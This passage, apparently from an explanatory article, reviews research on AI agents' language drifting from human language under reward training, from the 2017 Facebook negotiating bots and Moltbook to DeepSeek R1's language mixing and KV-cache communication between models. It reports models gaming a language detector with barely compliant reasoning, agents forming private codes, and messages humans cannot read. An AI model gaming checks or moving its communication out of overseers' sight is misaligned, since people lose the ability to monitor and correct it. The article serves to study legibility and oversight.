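They compared this with a method similar to Lewis and colleagues' supervised updates, which mixes a loss on human data into every training step. With a low weight on that loss, the German score nearly matched that of the new method, but the English drifted. Higher weights stopped the drift, and even put English 1.2 points ahead, but lowered the German score by between 0.9 and 3.6 points. This approach therefore requires setting the weight by hand and having good human data.

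Seeded iterated learning needs tuning as well. If the teacher trains for too long before the student imitates it, the student copies a language that has already drifted. The method also worked only while it was running. When the researchers stopped the teacher-student cycle after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary reward training, the English score dropped sharply each time. Even with the cycle running, the agents had trouble with rare words and sometimes wrote grammatical captions with the wrong meaning.

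Cogswell and colleagues separated what Q-bot asks from how it words the question. Their Q-bot learned English from single questions about pairs of similar photographs and never saw a human dialog. A "planner" chooses what to ask and passes a code of 128 four-way choices to a "speaker", which turns it into a sentence. The researchers then froze the speaker and trained the rest of Q-bot on longer games, with up to nine photographs and nine rounds. They also removed the opening caption used in 2017, which had left little for the dialog to add.

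When people answered the questions in place of A-bot, the new Q-bot guessed right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for a Q-bot with no training on the longer game. This is good evidence that the new Q-bot had learned something from the reward and that people could still understand it. The exception was the game with nine everyday photographs and nine rounds, where the new Q-bot scored 53 per cent with the automated A-bot and the conventional Q-bot scored 78 per cent. In that game, the conventional Q-bot's questions had a perplexity of about 41 under a model trained on human questions, compared with under 3 for the new Q-bot's.

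Freezing the speaker mattered less than the design suggests. When the researchers let it learn too, accuracy and perplexity hardly changed, although the questions looked somewhat less understandable. A first-stage penalty that discouraged the code from carrying unnecessary information made more difference. Most of the gain in accuracy came from keeping track of the answers, not from asking better questions. The reward may have done little damage to the English partly because it did not change the questions much.

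### The same choice in language models

Large language models also learn from human text first and train for reward later. The usual anchor is a penalty for moving away from the model as it stood before RL. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

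where *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, *r* the reward and π<sub>ref</sub> the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, trainers often estimate it token by token (a token is a word or part of one) from the difference in log-probabilities. If the new model gives a token a probability of one half and the starting model gave it one in a hundred, that token costs β × ln 50, or about 3.9β.

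The starting model takes the prompt as input, unlike the language model in Lee and colleagues' reward. In the translation game, it would give "punk" a low probability after a French sentence about a child, so the penalty should protect meaning as well as grammar, without needing pictures. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) treats this objective as the basic form of reward training for language models, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the penalty is also used for models that learn to reason from checkable answers. The penalty's strength varies, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics.

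DeepSeek had already seen a form of drift in R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through RL without first imitating worked solutions. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it sometimes mixed English and Chinese within the same piece of reasoning. Training included the penalty, but β was only 0.001, and the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. They therefore replaced it about 25 times over 10,400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model could change more than how far. R1-Zero was writing reasoning for its own use and had no partner to develop a code with, and a reader of both languages could presumably follow much of the mixture.

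A more artificial experiment shows that such a shift can happen without a reward for changing language. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), researchers taught a model to reason in both English and Chinese, then trained it with RL on one set of questions without rewarding either language. The model moved towards Chinese on those questions and on a second set that was not used in the RL.

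For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. If 950 words out of 1,000 are English, the model earns 0.95 on top of its other rewards. In a test on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, consistency got steadily worse during training without this reward and remained stable with it. Math results were about the same with the reward and coding results were slightly worse, which DeepSeek accepted in exchange for more readable reasoning. The reward counts words without checking what they mean, so a model that wrote "punk" for "child" would still earn the full reward.

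Later versions changed how the reward is calculated. *Think Natively* (2025) applies a fixed penalty of 1 if either the reasoning or the answer contains any other language. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) gives a mixed-language response to an English prompt 10 points less than the lowest score in its batch. *ReasonXL* (2026), which trains models to reason in German, Italian, Spanish and French, uses a language-identification program to score the reasoning and the answer separately, and weights the result at 0.2 in the total reward.

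Models can learn to get around such checks. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) re-examined the all-or-nothing rule alongside a second reward, based on a stronger model's judgment of how well the reasoning matched an English version. The trained model often wrote poor reasoning full of English and Chinese words, with just enough of the target language to pass the detector.

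## Checking whether agents have drifted from human language

A check for drift should begin with how the agents learned to talk. Strange text can come from agents that developed a code while training together for a reward, or from a fixed model imitating strange text it has read. Batra has commented publicly on one case of each.

### Training for reward or imitating text

In the summer of 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down two bots for inventing a language. The bots came from early runs of the project on negotiating over books, hats and balls, in which only the deal earned a reward. A linguist's Language Log post, *balls have zero to me to me to me to me to*, reproduces an exchange that *The Atlantic* had published that June. One bot, Bob, wrote "i can i i everything else", and the other, Alice, replied with the line quoted in the post's title. They continued like this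 for several turns, with small variations.

"There was no reward to sticking to English language," Batra said in a July interview with *Fast Company*'s design site, which Snopes quotes. He compared the result to shorthand, in which saying "the" five times might mean wanting five copies of an item. Kahn (2026) translates a similar line from the chatbot Bob as "I'll have three, and you have everything else" in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*.

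There is little evidence that the repeated words stood for numbers. A Facebook spokesperson told *The Atlantic* that such conversations sometimes still ended in a deal, but that doesn't show what the repetition meant. The linguist at Language Log thought the lines resembled what Google Translate produces when given nonsense. One way to find out would be to change the number of repeats and see whether the split the partner agent inferred also changed, but none of these accounts describes such a test.

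The claim about a shutdown was misleading, because the project continued. Mike Lewis told Snopes that the team had stopped the runs in which the bots drifted from English and then changed the training, because it wanted bots that could talk to people. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, traced how the story spread at the end of July, as websites combined the odd transcript with comparisons to the *Terminator* films and news agencies repeated it.

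Batra replied in a Facebook post, which BOOM dates to 31 July. Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017) quotes him as writing that agents "will often find unintuitive ways to maximise reward", and that changing an experiment's parameters is "NOT the same as 'unplugging' or 'shutting down AI'". If it were, he added, every AI researcher would be shutting down AI whenever they stopped a job on a machine. Snopes attributes some of these sentences to Lewis, but BOOM and Business Standard attribute the argument to Batra's post.

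People became alarmed again in early 2026 over Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents may post, because some agents appeared to be asking for encrypted channels or a secret language. Batra told Kahn, *Fortune*'s AI editor, that he was "seeing that same movie play out over and over again", with people reading intentions into things that have "perfectly reasonable mechanistic explanations". He said the agents' training data no doubt included coverage of the 2017 bots, and called the result "an echo of an echo of an echo". He also said it was unclear how much people had prompted the posts.

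Kahn distinguishes the Facebook bots, which were learning from reward when they drifted from English, from the agents on Moltbook, which were already trained language models with fixed parameters, writing the sort of thing that bots say in science fiction. Data from Moltbook's first three and a half days fit this explanation. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found that 34.1 per cent of messages were exact duplicates of viral templates. Since 93.5 per cent of comments received no reply, the agents also had little chance to develop a code together.

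Kahn then warned that agents that keep learning through RL and have to cooperate might well develop codes that people struggle to follow. He presented this as something Batra raised but did not quote him on it, so the prediction is best treated as Kahn's.

### Measuring three kinds of drift

After agents have trained for reward, researchers can measure how their language has changed. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) distinguish three kinds of drift. In their game, a speaker and a listener see the same two cartoon scenes, and the speaker has to describe one of them, the target, so that the listener picks it. In the invented examples below, the target shows a girl outdoors holding a red ball, and the other scene shows her outdoors with nothing in her hands.

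| Kind of drift | Message | What has gone wrong | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | "Girl girl ball the ball ball" | The grammar has broken down | Probability of the message under a model of English |
| Semantic | "The girl is holding a kite" | The agents use "kite" for a ball | Probability of the message under a model that also sees the target |
| Pragmatic | "The girl is outdoors" | The message fits both pictures, but the listener has learned that it means the one with the ball | An agent listener's success minus a person's |

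The first two measures don't require a human listener, and they are good at catching gross failures. For example, one speaker that learned from captions and then trained for reward, with no penalty for drifting from English, produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. But these measures can miss the third kind of drift completely.

More worryingly, reward training made the captioning model harder for people to understand. Before it, people listening to the model picked the right picture 78 per cent of the time. After the model had been trained with rewards alongside an agent listener, that listener was right 82 per cent of the time, but people only 62 per cent. Adding the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model raised the human figure to 69 per cent, still lower than before reward training. A speaker that had never learned English reached 98 per cent with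 its partner but only 50 per cent, the same as chance, with people.

Lazaridou and colleagues then asked whether pragmatic drift could occur even when the messages were in good English. They limited the speaker to captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. When reward training changed only how the speaker chose captions, the agent listener scored 88 per cent and human listeners scored 92 per cent. When it also changed the networks both agents used to process the pictures, the agent listener scored 96 per cent and human listeners scored 88 per cent.

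In one game, the speaker's message was "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess which picture it meant, yet the agent listener chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the two agents had attached some extra meaning to the sentence, perhaps that the hat was yellow, or something about the brightness of the pixels.

This is strong evidence that reading a log isn't enough to detect drift, although the damage to human understanding was modest. People lost 4 points while the agent listener gained 8, so the agents seem to have added a private signal to English more than they replaced it. The researchers also found that a listener trained on well-chosen human captions and then kept fixed predicted fairly well how people would do, so it can give a warning without a new human study.

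### Putting a person in the partner's place

Batra's group had already run a test with people in 2017. In *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, including Batra, Parikh and Das, replaced Q-bot with a human player in a game called GuessWhich. The player sees a caption and a pool of similar photographs, and asks A-bot nine questions about the secret photograph. The player then clicks on photographs until they find it. The fewer guesses they need, the better the team has done.

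Online workers played 560 games, half with the supervised A-bot and half with the version trained further for reward. They needed an average of 6.86 guesses with the supervised A-bot and 7.19 with the reward-trained one, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also rated the two about equally on six qualities, including accuracy, fluency and how well A-bot understood their questions.

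Chattopadhyay and colleagues concluded that the machines' improvement at working with each other had not carried over to working with people. Their comparison of the average number of guesses for all six possible teams suggests a more specific explanation.

| Questioner | Supervised A-bot | Reward-trained A-bot |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Supervised Q-bot | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Reward-trained Q-bot | 4.7 | 4.7 |

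Reward training both bots saved 0.9 guesses, but almost all of the gain came from Q-bot. Switching only A-bot to its reward-trained version saved 0.3 guesses with the supervised Q-bot and none with the reward-trained one. A-bot therefore had little advantage to lose when a person took over the questions. The study was also too small to rule out a gain of 0.3 guesses with people. Judging from the reported margins of error, the true difference could range from about 0.4 fewer guesses with the reward-trained A-bot to about 1.1 more.

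This makes the result easier to reconcile with the human study by Das and colleagues, in which people found the right photograph more easily after reading the reward-trained bots' dialogs. Those readers benefited from Q-bot's questions, which had become less repetitive. In GuessWhich, people asked their own questions, so the system was missing Q-bot, the part that had improved most. Neither study found that A-bot had become harder to understand.

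Chattopadhyay and colleagues recommended pairing Q-bot with a person who would answer its questions. Cogswell and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2020, but they used a new Q-bot designed not to drift from English, so their success doesn't show how understandable the 2017 Q-bot was.

### Whether RL makes language models harder to read

Today's language models are trained for reward on a much larger scale, usually without other agents. Rewarding correct answers does not constrain how a model words its reasoning. The clearest measured effect is that models mix languages as they reason, which led DeepSeek to add a language-consistency reward when training R1.

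Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, gave 500 maths problems, in Chinese and in English, to models from different stages of training. A Qwen model trained on human examples and preferences switched languages on 8.8 per cent of the Chinese problems. QwQ-32B-Preview, a related model also trained to produce correct answers, switched on 77.4 per cent. The two models may differ in other ways, but the researchers also followed a single model through reinforcement learning and found that it mixed languages more as training went on.

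When Li and colleagues forced QwQ-32B-Preview to answer the Chinese problems only in Chinese, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. But the same restriction improved its results on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. Mixing languages sometimes works better, so reward training can favour it for the same reason it favoured invented codes.

The amount of mixing varied widely. On English problems, QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages only 0.6 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues also found less mixing in R1-Zero than in R1, the opposite of what DeepSeek had reported, and suggested that their method of generating text might be the reason. A bilingual reader would have little trouble with many of the switches, such as the English word "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that mixing increases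 with task difficulty but that final answers tend to stay in the user's language, so someone who reads only the answers would probably miss the mixing.

Text that stays in one language can still be hard to follow if it leaves out steps. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested this on 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models. They showed weaker models progressively longer portions of each piece and recorded how often those models reached the right answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help the weaker models less (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh out of 12 for how much its reasoning helped.

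Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are large exceptions, though. Both were among the four most accurate models, and they ranked first and third for helpfulness. Roytburg and colleagues compared finished models that differ in many ways, so their correlation can't show that RL caused the difference. The readers in their study were small language models, which may have trouble with reasoning that a person would follow easily.

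*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* examines RL more directly, using Qwen2.5 models. One of its measures is whether a verifier that sees only the reasoning can reach an unambiguous answer. Rewarding correct answers does not guarantee this. These studies suggest that RL can change a model's language and doesn't reliably make its reasoning clear, but they don't establish a general decline in how well people can read that reasoning.

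### Private conventions between language models

Kahn's distinction between agents in training and fixed models helps explain Moltbook, but fixed models can also drift from English. In *GlossoGen*, one agent sees the symptoms of a fictional alien and another knows the treatments. Every character they send uses up time. The researchers ran 120 games of 15 rounds each with three strong models, varying the time limit and whether the agents could confer between rounds.

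The agents' messages had an average perplexity of about 320 under an English language model when the agents had plenty of time and no discussions, and about 1,700 when they had little time and held discussions between rounds. The agents had agreed on abbreviations and kept them in their context, the text that a model can consult as it writes, without any change to the models' parameters. Two weaker models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, failed to invent a code under the same pressure. But weaker models could learn an existing code by watching it in use, without seeing the discussions in which other agents had defined it.

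The researchers describe these codes as incomprehensible to humans. Perplexity alone can't show that, because an abbreviation can be unlikely English and still easy to guess. A person with access to the discussions might also find the definitions there, which was not possible with the 2017 negotiating bots.

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) found almost the reverse in an experiment with no pressure to be brief. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, pairs described abstract figures to each other for 50 turns. Pairs of GPT-5 agents improved from 56 to 99 per cent accuracy, but their messages stayed long, averaging 56 words by the end. Pairs of people improved from 81 to 93 per cent and cut their messages from 20 words to 6. Mixed pairs reached only about 70 per cent accuracy.

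The mixed pairs resemble the human listeners in the "Mike has a hat" experiment, since the messages were in English but still worked better between machines. The cause may be different, though. Two copies of GPT-5 interpret pictures in the same way from the start, so they could understand each other better without having developed any private conventions. Telling GPT-5 to write short, humanlike descriptions made mixed pairs somewhat more accurate, but they were still much less accurate than pairs of people.

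Other studies found weaker conventions or none. Jones and colleagues cite an experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which AI pairs became less accurate over successive rounds. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports that agents succeeded in similar games without forming agreements specific to their partner. The models in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) formed conventions less than people do, even after training designed to teach the skill. Jones and colleagues also cite Vaduguru and colleagues, who rewarded a model for being understood and brief. It developed conventions that worked with human listeners. So reward doesn't have to produce a private code if the training also keeps the language useful to people.

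The agents in *GlossoGen* and the GPT-5 pairs had fixed parameters, so neither experiment tests what happens when two large language models train together for a shared reward. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that readable messages are "not automatically stable" under such training. That is a reasonable inference from the earlier experiments it cites, but those used much simpler agents.

### When there is no text to read

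All of these checks require agents to exchange words or symbols. In 2017, Das and Batra made their bots use symbols partly so that people could read the dialogs and join in. But in their *TarMAC* (2018), a system for teams of agents that have to coordinate their actions, the agents send each other vectors and learn what to put in them from the task reward alone.

As *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, each agent sends a message with a "key", and each receiver has a "query" that determines which messages matter to it. Agent *j* receives a weighted sum of the messages:

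$$c_j=\sum_i \alpha_{ji}\,v_i$$

Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is the message from agent *i*, and the weight *α<sub>ji</sub>* is larger the better *j*'s query matches *i*'s key. The weights add up to 1. If one weight is 0.9, an observer knows that *j* is listening mostly to that sender but still doesn't know what the message means. TarMAC notes that one could force the messages into discrete symbols or train a decoder afterwards. But Task & Talk showed that discrete symbols can be just as hard to interpret.

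Researchers are now applying a similar idea to language models, mainly for speed. As a model reads, it stores keys and values for each token in a KV cache. Normally one agent writes a message and the next processes it from the beginning, but the first can pass on its cache instead. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) use a small trained adapter to translate one model's cache for another, and report communication 8.5 times faster than with text. The method in *Think Before You Speak* (2026) needs no training and shortens the wait for the first token by a factor of up to 12.2.

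These systems differ from TarMAC in where the vectors get their meaning. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey, explains that they reuse what large models have already learned, whereas earlier agents usually learned their messages together from scratch. People can therefore lose the ability to read the agents' messages without any language drift. The practice was still experimental in August 2026, when *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) described deployed multi-agent systems as coordinating exclusively in natural language. If deployed systems switch to vectors, perplexity will have no words to score, and a person will need a decoder to take a partner's place. The decoder's translations would also need checking.
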